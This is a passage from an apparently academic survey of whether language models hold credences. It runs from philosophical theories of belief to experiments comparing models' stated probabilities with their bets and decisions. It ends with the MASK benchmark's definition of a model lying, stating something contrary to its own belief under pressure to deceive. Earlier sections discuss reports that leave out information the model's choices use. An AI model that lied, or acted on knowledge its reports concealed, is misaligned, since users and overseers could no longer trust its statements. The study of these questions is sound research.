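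Interpretationism avoids much of the trouble with defining credences by bets. The puritan who refuses to gamble does many other things that an interpreter can use as evidence. Charity may even allow an interpreter to distinguish Nora from Piet, who made identical choices although their credences in a price cut were 1/2 and 2/3. An interpreter who knew what evidence each had seen could assign each the credence which that evidence supports. But evidence is often compatible with several credences, and then the interpreter again has only their choices to use.

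Eric Schwitzgebel, another American philosopher, also starts from what people are disposed to do, but he doesn't look for the best interpretation of the whole person. On his dispositional view, someone believes that there is beer in the fridge if they fit the profile of a person who believes it, which means they would say so if asked, go to the fridge if they wanted a beer, and feel surprised to find none there. People can fit a profile in part. Schwitzgebel describes a man who has read that a bridge is closed, and would say so, but drives towards it the next morning out of habit. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described everything the man is disposed to do, there is no further fact about whether he believes the bridge is closed.

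Schwitzgebel's view works well for a model that writes 70% but won't pay more than 0.60 for the bet. The model partly fits the profile for a credence of 0.7 and partly fits the profile for a lower one, and there need not be a hidden number that settles which credence it has. The parts of a profile that involve feelings, such as surprise, are harder to apply to a model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions whether dispositions to have experiences belong in an account of belief at all. If they do, a model without experiences can fit only part of any profile.

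### Beliefs as states that produce behaviour

Dennett cited a designer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was a good guide to how the program played, but the program contained no such instruction. It brought its queen out early because of the combined effect of many other rules. Dennett concluded that a system can have a belief without containing anything that corresponds to it. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, replied that his theory was about thoughts that occur as steps in a system's processing, and that the thought about the queen was never such a step.

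For Fodor, a belief is an internal state with causal powers and a content that can be true or false. It must also largely obey everyday generalizations, for example that people who want a beer and believe there is one in the fridge tend to go to the fridge. *AI Wellbeing* applies this test to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written memories and plans. In such an agent, a belief could be a line in a notes file, such as "the bakery closes at six", that the program reads before it plans the day. According to *AI Wellbeing*, it is hard to resist the conclusion that these agents have beliefs by Fodor's standard.

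A language model on its own has no notes file, so the representations would have to be in its activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein review the leading theories of what makes a state represent something. Some require the state to carry information about the thing, and others require it to have arisen because it was useful for carrying that information. They argue that language models have internal representations on these theories. Beliefs also require dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive.

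Keeling and Street claim that scientists mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. They also claim that models plausibly have such credences, and that current techniques may still fail to track them.

They support the claim about meaning by ruling out two alternatives. They argue that "The model is 75% confident" isn't shorthand for a token probability, because scientists attribute credences about all sorts of subjects, not only about which word comes next. Nor is it shorthand for a number engineered to be well calibrated, because many of these scientists say they want honest models and warn about models that imitate a calibrated person. The warning would be pointless if a calibrated number were all they wanted. This seems right about what many scientists mean, but it doesn't show that they have the right theory of credence, since an interpretationist can also hold that the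 sentence is literally true.

The argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that credences might best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left", and then describe the layout. Credences about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also often use probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street reply that this would also be possible if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Also, a state that only marks sentences as true or false lacks the degrees that a credence has.

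Keeling and Street object to the techniques on the grounds that the software picks a written number partly at random, so a single report may differ from the credence by chance. This objection is weak on its own, because a thermometer with random errors still measures temperature, and they themselves suggest looking at many reports. Their stronger objection is that no known mechanism ties the share of yes answers to a credence.

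### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Ramsey and Savage inferred credences from preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this method would work for language models, which may have no stable preferences, can't receive payment and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change every activation in a model and restart it with no memory of the last trial, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network. They keep decision theory's standards for credences, such as the rules of probability and proper scoring rules, but don't infer credences from preferences.

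They also argued that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much, because models didn't plan far ahead and acted on the world almost entirely through text. That argument is much weaker now that models run code, send emails and carry out long tasks.

In their account, an internal state is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used. An invented example for each condition shows a state that fails only that condition.

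Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Suppose a model is trained on an encyclopedia of consistent falsehoods. It marks "Paris is in Italy" as true and relies on that mark whenever it plans a trip. Its marks fit together, work the same way for every subject and guide what it writes, but they are inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude such a state because they want beliefs to explain a model's success. They concede that requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training might be more appealing philosophically, but say this is much harder to test. Most people would say that this model believes Paris is in Italy, so accuracy doesn't seem to be part of what a belief is, although accuracy about well-known facts is a good way to find beliefs in an ordinary model.

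Coherence means that credences obey the rules of probability and don't depend on wording. Suppose a state is right about every settled fact but gives 0.8 to the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and 0.7 to the claim that the number is odd. The two credences should add up to 1, but an accuracy test wouldn't detect the error because nobody knows the answer. The example has to involve an open question, since a state that was right about every sentence and its negation would automatically be coherent. Coherence alone proves little, because a state that tracked what is true in a consistent novel would also be coherent.

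Uniformity means the state has the same form for every topic. A network might record its judgments about cities along one direction in its activations and those about plants along another, and still combine them correctly. A probe trained on claims about cities would then fail on claims about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect better tools to make it easier to satisfy. Uniformity therefore concerns how easily we can measure a belief. We wouldn't deny that people have beliefs if their brains turned out to store beliefs about different topics differently.

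Use means that the model draws on the state to decide what to write. A state could record truths accurately, coherently and uniformly while nothing later in the network depended on it, like a thermometer in a house whose heating runs on a timer. Researchers can test for use by changing the state. If they shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model stops recommending umbrellas, it was probably using the state. But a liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does but says different things, so researchers can't tell what a change in belief should do to the output unless they know what the model is trying to achieve. Researchers who study internal states therefore still have to separate belief from desire, as Ramsey did with people's choices.

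### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state could pass tests like these and be an acceptance rather than a belief, a distinction the philosopher Michael Bratman drew in 1992. To accept something is to take it for granted when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A builder who thinks her bricks will probably arrive on Monday may plan the week as if they won't, because an idle crew is expensive. What she accepts guides her actions and has to fit with her other plans, and people can accept things about any subject.

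Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones is too crude for this, and they think that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project. They raise the same worry about fragmented believers, who draw on different beliefs in different contexts.

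They compare the problem to one in the study of weakly electric fish, which sense objects by distortions in their own electric fields. Biologists had been testing the fish with signals spread over the whole body. When they observed the fish catching prey, they realised that signals from prey affect a much smaller part of the body. Tests with similarly localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the biologists would otherwise have missed.

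This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have found beliefs by running a probe on a list of true and false sentences. But behaviour alone doesn't separate belief from acceptance either, because a person with a fixed credence also acts differently when the stakes change. Suppose the builder has a credence of 0.8 that the bricks will arrive on Monday, and postponing the work costs 500 euros. If an idle crew would cost 1,000 euros, she should go ahead, since her expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If it would cost 5,000, the expected loss is 1,000 and she should postpone. Her credence and the costs are enough to explain the change of plan, without supposing an acceptance as well.

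If a model were planning the building work, a researcher could vary the cost of an idle crew and measure the candidate state each time. If the value stays near 0.8 while the plan changes, the state is behaving like a credence, but if the value drops sharply as soon as the crew becomes expensive, the state is more like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede don't reject research on activations, and drawing their own distinction seems to require it.

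### The table and the actor

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but the programmers who chose the lines would have done all the thinking. If it printed that Ladoga is larger than Onega, this would be evidence of what the programmers believed. Yet an interpreter could still usefully attribute beliefs to the machine during that hour.

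Interpretationists can reply that nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up every answer in a stored list. If only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's machine was only ever an imaginary case, and a definition of belief should be correct for imaginary cases too. A better reply is that a believer must produce its behaviour efficiently, without a list of all the answers. Language models meet this requirement. A network whose weights fill a few terabytes can't store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, so it has to construct most of its answers from reusable components. Anyone who adds such a requirement, however, no longer defines belief by behaviour alone. Yetman (2024), in *Representation in Large Language Models*, argues on more general grounds that behavioural tests can't settle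 what a model represents, because performance and underlying competence don't determine each other.

Acting poses a different difficulty for views that define belief by behaviour. Suppose a woman knows that the earth is round but plays a flat-earther, and stays in character when she talks, bets and books her holidays. If she would drop the act for a large enough reward, a dispositionalist can use that disposition to distinguish her from a real flat-earther. An interpretationist can attribute to her a wish to stay in character, which predicts when she will stop. But if nothing would ever make her drop the act, her behaviour gives an interpreter no reason to think that she believes the earth is round. A representationalist can still say that she works out each line from what she thinks a flat-earther would say, and that she also has a view of her own.

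That second view makes her an actor. If a network represented what a helpful assistant would say about Lake Ladoga and, separately, how large the lake is, we could reasonably say that it was playing the assistant. If it used a single representation for everything, it would make little sense to call its answers an act. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which models playing historical figures kept their internal representations of truth largely intact, which suggests that some role-play in models is acting in this sense.

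### Whose belief it is

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, with no authentic voice of its own underneath. If they are right, it isn't obvious who could have the beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026) use "illusionists" for people who think the characters are merely projections in the user's mind and have no beliefs either. Jonathan Birch, for example, argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next.

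Most interpretationists don't attribute beliefs to the weights, because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Hardware is also a poor candidate, since one processor may serve many users at once and a single conversation may move between servers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation. He credits it with quasi-beliefs, which are states that an interpreter would call beliefs, whether or not they really are. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. An interpretationist could answer that we can predict ELIZA's behaviour better from its short script than from any desire.

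In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein says each conversation is its own agent with its own beliefs. He suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs for the whole model.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how a model processes a conversation. At each new token, the network retrieves information computed at earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links, one for each combination of 100 earlier positions, 80 layers and 8 sets of stored values. Some of these links seem to carry plans. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to it. If a different model took over mid-line, it would have only the text, not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. For this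 reason, Beckmann and Butlin think that a conversation that switches models contains two minds in succession.

They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, meaning a stable character that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant. Long conversations can push some models into a different persona that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment with the model Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation and altered the stored activations for the model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked ten times who it was. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model", so the persona depended on more than the words of the conversation. Each persona in a conversation might count as a separate believer, or a persona might count as a single believer wherever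 the model adopts it. One objection to the first option is that a new persona can still draw on everything the model computed under the old one, much as people keep their memories when their personality changes.

What counts as an inconsistency depends on whether the believer is the model's weights or each conversation. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.70 that Ladoga is larger than Onega in one conversation and 0.40 in another, and would bet at those rates. Take a ticket that pays 1 if Ladoga is larger. A bookmaker can buy it from the second conversation for 0.40 and sell it to the first for 0.70. If the weights are the believer, they lose 0.30 whichever lake is larger, which is a Dutch book. If each conversation is a separate believer, the bookmaker has profited from a disagreement between two believers, and the trades don't show that either is inconsistent.

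| Who gives 0.70 and who gives 0.40 | The weights believe | The conversation believes | The persona believes, wherever it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant in two conversations | conflict within one believer | disagreement between two | conflict within one believer |
| Two personas in one conversation | conflict within one believer | conflict or a change of mind | disagreement between two |
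| Two personas in two conversations | conflict within one believer | disagreement between two | disagreement between two |

A conflict within one believer needn't be irrational. On the standard theory, someone whose credences are *P*₀ and who learns *E* should move to

*P*₁(*A*) = *P*₀(*A* | *E*).

If one conversation includes a page from an atlas and the other a page from an unreliable travel blog, the same starting credences could lead to 0.70 in one and 0.40 in the other. Beckmann and Butlin similarly compare a persona with contradictory beliefs in two conversations to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But if the conversations differ only in a poem the user pasted in before asking about the lakes, the evidence doesn't justify the gap, and anyone who attributes both numbers to the weights has to call the weights incoherent. For someone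 who attributes beliefs to conversations, the gap may show only that the poem helped produce a believer with a different opinion. If an experimenter finds that a probability stated in one conversation doesn't match a bet made in another, this shows that a believer is inconsistent only if the same believer gave both.

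## Experiments comparing what models say with what they choose

If a model has one credence in a claim, the probability it states and the choices it makes should both reflect that credence. Since 2025 several research groups have tested whether language models behave this way. They usually ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, repeat this over many cases, and check whether a single credence per case could explain both. The results have changed as models have improved, and also depend on the kind of decision.

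### Bets against a model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, using both a written probability and token probabilities. Then they gave the model an imaginary $100, told it the market's probability, and asked it to bet in a way that would maximize a stated utility.

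The best bet depends on both the model's credence and the market's probability. A model with a credence of 0.70 should bet on yes if the market's probability is 0.60 and on no if it is 0.80. If utility is proportional to money, the model should stake all $100. If utility is the logarithm of money, the model should stake only $25 on yes at 0.60, because large losses then matter more than equally large gains.

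When the models knew the true probability, most of them bet well. Offered a bet on a fair coin at a market probability of 0.25 or 0.75, six of the seven always chose the better side, and GPT-4o and two Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount. On real events, the models bet on the side their confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in a majority of cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets than not betting would have been.

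The interference problem could again explain part of this. The models gave their confidence without seeing the market's probability, which is evidence about the event. A model that lowered its probability from 0.70 to 0.65 on learning that the market was at 0.60 should stake $12.50 instead of $25. But yes would still be the better bet as long as the model's probability stayed above the market's. Learning from the market can therefore explain small bets, but it doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side.

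The bets weren't random, because the sides a model chose under the two utilities had a correlation of about 90%. Something stable guided the bets, but the model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of it. In Todasco's pilot, by contrast, models that staked more were more often right. The two results are compatible, because a stake can be informative about accuracy even if it doesn't match a probability the model gives elsewhere.

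Pal and colleagues found weaker mismatches in two other experiments. In one, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this most consistently.

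Better calibration barely predicted agreement between confidence and action, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act consistently on badly calibrated probabilities, or state well-calibrated ones and ignore them.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for the mismatches. Their methods may have failed to measure the confidence the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence. They suspect both are partly true. A third possibility is that a model has a credence and acts on it but doesn't adopt the utility in the prompt. To rule that out, a researcher needs a test that works whatever utilities the model has.

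### A test for any utility

Khurram Yamin and colleagues designed such a test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model reads patients' records and states the probability that each patient has heart disease. In a separate conversation, it decides whether to diagnose each patient with it. The researchers know which patients are ill, but they don't know how bad the model considers a missed case or a false alarm.

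Their sufficiency condition requires the stated probability to contain all the information about the illness that the model's choice reveals. In symbols, with *p* for the stated probability,

Pr(ill | *p*, choice) = Pr(ill | *p*).

If a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, its reports are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the model then diagnoses heart disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 are ill, and clears the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. Half of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with a sixth of those it cleared, so its diagnoses used information that its reported probabilities didn't reflect.

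If 0.30 captured all the information a model had about each of these patients, the model could pick out the ill ones only by luck, whatever its utility. The utility would still affect how many patients it diagnosed, since a model that gives more weight to missed cases will diagnose more of them than one that gives more weight to false alarms.

A model that reported random numbers and made random choices would also meet the sufficiency condition, because its choices would reveal nothing. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity condition, which requires choices to shift steadily with the report. Write *q*ₐ(*p*) for how often the model takes action *a* when it reports *p*, and *d*ₐ for how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. For any two reports *p* < *p*′,

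Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) · *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) · *d*ₐ.

For example, *d* could be 0 for clearing a patient, 0.5 for putting off the decision and 1 for a diagnosis. If a model clears 80% of patients, puts off the decision for 15% and diagnoses 5% when it reports 0.2, the sum is 0.125. If the shares are 20%, 30% and 50% when it reports 0.6, the sum is 0.65. The sum is higher for the higher report, so the condition holds for these two reports. Since the researchers don't know the values of *d*, they look for any values that make the sum rise from each group of reports to the next. A model fails only if no such values exist.

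The two conditions come from a theory of agents that are nearly rational. Such an agent chooses its probabilities of acting, λₐ, to maximize

Σ λₐ · EU(*a*) − *C*(λ),

where EU(*a*) is the expected utility of an action given the agent's credence, and *C* is a penalty that usually makes the agent spread its choices over several actions. With one common penalty, an agent that has two options worth 1 and 0 takes the better one about 73% of the time. Other penalties describe agents that stay close to a default policy, or that guard against the worst case.

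Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if some agent of this kind (in a slightly broadened class) could hold the stated probabilities as its credences and produce the same data. When a model meets them, no further test on the same data could distinguish it from such an agent without assuming something about the model's utility. They describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" that the model holds the belief.

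Passing the test also doesn't establish the scale of a model's credences. A model that halved every credence before reporting it would still meet both conditions, because patients with equal credences would get equal reports and those with higher credences would get higher reports. If it diagnosed illness whenever its credence was at least 0.5, it would do so whenever it reported at least 0.25. An agent whose reports matched its credences would make the same choices if it thought a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm. Nora and Piet made identical choices with different credences for the same reason. The test can show that reports leave something out, but it can't show that a reported 0.25 is the model's actual credence.

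An action's utility may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the record. Without this restriction, one could explain any choice by saying that the model prefers that action for patients with that record, and the choices would not be evidence about belief. The drawback is that a model with a special concern for older patients might appear to be hiding knowledge. If older patients with a report of 0.30 are ill more often than younger ones with the same report, extra diagnoses among the older patients will carry information that the report lacks, even if the model never detected the difference in risk.

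### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used records of patients with and without structural heart disease or diabetes, and cases of feverish and crying children simulated from probability networks that a paediatric expert had built. They tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task with five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

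All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the sufficiency condition. Correcting the stated probabilities for poor calibration did not change this. To measure how much information the stated probabilities lacked, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's choice together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the choice reduced the prediction error.

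| Model setting | Heart disease | Average of the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 18.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but an improvement of 10% or more on heart disease isn't negligible. For the fever cases, the improvement averaged about 2%, so the task also affects how well a stated probability summarizes what a model knows.

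The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose. Six were compatible with a flat or rising pattern, and only Llama 4 Scout's choices on the fever cases clearly violated monotonicity.

A model can fail the sufficiency test without concealing anything. If it thinks that one patient has a 31% risk and another a 34% risk but writes "30%" for both, rounding removes information that its choices may use. A model may also reason differently each time it reads a record, so it can notice a symptom in the second conversation that it overlooked in the first. Two honest doctors who read the same file would fail the test in the same way, because one doctor's decision would contain information about the patient that the other's estimate doesn't. If each conversation is a separate believer, the test may partly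 detect disagreement between believers.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for such noise. In their study from September 2026, a model's credence is a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and each answer is an imperfect measurement of it. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf, in which most players try to unmask hidden enemies, is one of the werewolves;
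- whether a social-science experiment found a higher average outcome in one condition than in the other.

For every case, each of nine models gave 16 responses. One was a numerical probability, two were likelihoods chosen from a list, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the written probabilities scatter around *z*. For a decision *j*, they assumed that

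logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds *z*/(1 − *z*). The model is as likely to say yes as no when logit(*z*) = −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*, and β*ⱼ* sets how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose the switch comes at *z* = 0.2 and β is 2. The model then says yes 94% of the time at *z* = 0.5 and 16% of the time at *z* = 0.1. As β grows, the choices come closer to a strict rule of saying yes above 0.2 and no below it.

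Without these restrictions, a single number such as *z* = 0.4137 could stand for any list of 16 answers, and a good fit would not be evidence about belief. With them, *z* has to shift every decision in the expected direction, so a model whose answers were inconsistent would be hard to predict.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number didn't help, which is some evidence that the answers vary along one dimension.

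Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the domains and applied it to the third. They also fitted it to some ways of describing a decision and applied it to another. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate in both tests. An equation that only described how the models respond to one set of prompts would probably have predicted poorly.

The finding that one stated probability carries over 90% of the predictive power comes from the same equation. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* once from the written number alone and once from all the answers except the one they wanted to predict, and compared how much each improved on guessing. Guessing ranks 50% of cases correctly, so if they got 86% right using the written number and 90% using all the other answers, the share would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%. A researcher therefore loses little by asking the best models a single plain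 question, although the written number is a much poorer summary for weak models.

Smolin and Wilder also checked sufficiency using the inferred *z* in place of a single report. For highly capable models, a decision added little information about the truth beyond *z*, with a relative violation below 5%. This fits the idea that noise in single reports explains some of the failures in the medical tasks, but the support is weak. They inferred *z* partly from the decision they were checking, so that decision had less information left to add.

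The single hidden number resembles a credence in that it predicts both the model's written probabilities and its decisions under quite different payoffs. Predicting many responses would not by itself make it a credence, since one thermometer reading would also predict when sixteen thermostats wired to it switch on and off. But an interpretationist may count it as one because it predicts both probabilities and decisions.

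### The same choice in three forms

Twelve of the 13 decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study came in matched triplets, which present the same problem in three ways. In one triplet about kidney disease, the prompts tell the model:

- to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- to accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
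- to decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as a false alarm.

With a credence of *p*, the bet has an expected gain of 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 0.2. In units of one false alarm, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from screening and 4*p* from not screening. Screening has the lower expected loss when 1 − *p* < 4*p*, which is also when *p* is above 0.2. For a patient with a 25% risk, the bet gains 0.25 points on average, and screening has an expected loss of 0.75, compared with 1.00 for not screening. The answer to all three prompts should therefore be yes at a 25% risk and no at 15%.

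The equation gives the point at which each model switches. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, switched close to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. Weaker models switched at different points for different forms, and their higher thresholds for bets could reflect risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have something like a degree of belief, because their choices all rise and fall with one number. But they think this number isn't on the probability scale. Such a model might treat one patient as riskier than another in every task, yet there would be no fact about whether its credence that a patient had the disease was 0.2 or 0.3.

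The triplets use payoffs fixed by the prompt, which Yamin's test lacked. A model that halved all its reports would therefore appear to switch at half the instructed threshold. But this reveals the halving only if the model adopts those payoffs, and a skewed threshold alone can't show whether it does.

Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, in which written reasoning explained about half of the variation in stated probabilities, also covered decisions. They generated 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and collected all 16 answers after each one. Answers usually predicted other answers that followed the same reasoning better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The difference was sometimes large, but predictions across different reasoning were still clearly better than chance. The network therefore seems to supply a rough opinion about a case, which the reasoning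 in each conversation then moves up or down.

### Credences inferred from decisions

Comparing the two kinds of credence directly requires a series of decisions with different penalties for errors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases and one new case. They asked for the probability of a positive outcome, to be scored by the quadratic rule, and separately asked for nine decisions. They set the penalties so that the model should predict a positive outcome only if its probability was at least 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If a model predicts a positive outcome at every threshold up to 0.6 but not from 0.7 upwards, its decisions imply a credence between 0.6 and 0.7.

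This works only if the decisions switch once. A model that says yes at 0.3, no at 0.4 and yes again at 0.5 isn't acting on any single credence. The share of cases with a single switch varied greatly between models, particularly when each past case had five features.

| Model setting | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 98% |
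| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 82% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 94% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 59% | 45% |

In the single-switch cases, stated and inferred credences were close for the top three settings but further apart for Llama, for Qwen and for GPT-5.5 without reasoning. These results are far better than those of Pal and colleagues, but the models are newer and the task is easier to control, since all the evidence is in the prompt and no market price interferes.

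Sun and colleagues also examined why GPT-5.5's decisions sometimes differed from its reports. With medium reasoning, the two agreed 98.4% of the time in separate conversations and 100% of the time when the researchers replaced the evidence with the model's own stated probability. Since the model made no errors when given the probability, the few mismatches probably arose because it reached a different estimate when deciding. Without reasoning, agreement was 87.0% in separate conversations and 87.7% with the probability supplied, so the model seems to have had trouble with the decision itself, unless it ignored the number it was given.

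Reasoning before answering complicates the comparison of words with choices. Smolin and Wilder's prompts ask models to reason before every answer. A model deciding about screening may write that the risk is about 25%, note that the threshold is 20%, and answer yes. Its decision then rests on a second stated probability, so its agreement with the first is less impressive than agreement between a person's words and an unreflective bet. If the model needs the written estimate to decide, the estimate still plays a causal role that a credence ought to play. But the agreement is then evidence about conversations in which the model works out a number, and much weaker evidence about choices it makes without one.

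Training can also make a model's reports and decisions agree less often. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated hail forecasts. When they rewarded only accurate probabilities, the average squared error of the reports fell by 0.13, but the reports agreed with decisions made in separate conversations 16 percentage points less often. When they rewarded only good decisions, the decisions improved greatly and the reports hardly at all. If one credence had produced both, we would expect improving it to improve both. Perhaps the model had no such credence, or perhaps it had one and training changed only how the network turned it into words or actions. But in another task, which used tables of data, training on reports brought the decisions closer to the reports.

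### Tests of coherence

Other researchers leave choices aside and ask whether a model's stated probabilities fit one another. Suppose a model doesn't know whether a patient smokes. It puts the probability of smoking at 0.3, and the probability of heart disease at 0.4 for a smoker and 0.1 for a non-smoker. Its probability of heart disease should then be

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Yamin and colleagues ran this kind of check on their four tasks. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true frequencies. The models whose choices best fitted their reports weren't reliably the most coherent, so coherence and consistency between reports and choices seem to be distinct properties. That makes sense, because someone can sincerely hold inconsistent opinions and act on each of them.

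*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities sum to 1, whether a more specific claim gets a probability no higher than a more general one, and whether equivalent descriptions get the same probability. Models' answers often broke these rules across conversations, but the stronger models' answers mostly followed them within one. Coherence is easier to achieve within a conversation because a model can use its earlier answers. If it has just given rain a probability of 0.7, it needs only subtraction to give 0.3 to no rain.

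Coherent credences should also change in line with Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives. For example, if a patient has a 0.10 probability of having a disease, and a positive test is nine times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, a positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 0.50. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models fitted the theorem better than smaller ones.

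Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. They measured how far each departed from Bayes' theorem, a quantity they call the information processing gap. Some methods came close to the theorem, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact calculation with the model's own probabilities, from which Chen and colleagues infer that those probabilities are inaccurate. For example, if a model overstates how reliable a medical test is, applying Bayes' theorem strictly will carry the mistake into its conclusion, while a habit of adjusting its estimate by less than the theorem requires may partly correct it.

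This makes it hard to say what the model's credence was. If the model knew that the test was unreliable, its cautious conclusion reflected its belief better than the reliability it stated for the test. If its caution was only a habit that happened to suit this case, the stated reliability may have been what it believed. The coherence test shows that the numbers conflict, but not which one to discard.

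A coherent credence also shouldn't drift predictably, since someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow has reason to be more confident now. *From Drift to Coherence* tested this by repeatedly resampling models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The answers drifted at first and then settled into a coherent distribution. If the settled distribution is the model's credence, the first answer is a biased measurement of it. But the procedure may equally have created an opinion the model didn't have when it was first asked.

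None of these tests requires a view about what happens inside the network. *BASIL* (2025), which studies how models' probabilities change when they defer to users, uses "belief" to mean only the probability a model gives when asked, and explicitly doesn't assume an internal state behind it. That operational definition suits a study of stated probabilities, but under it a model can't have a private belief that differs from its answer.

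### Lying as a departure from an elicited belief

To detect lies, researchers need a definition of belief that allows what a model believes to differ from what it says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it isn't under pressure to deceive, as long as it answers related questions consistently. A model lies if it makes a statement that conflicts with this belief in order to get someone to accept the statement as true.

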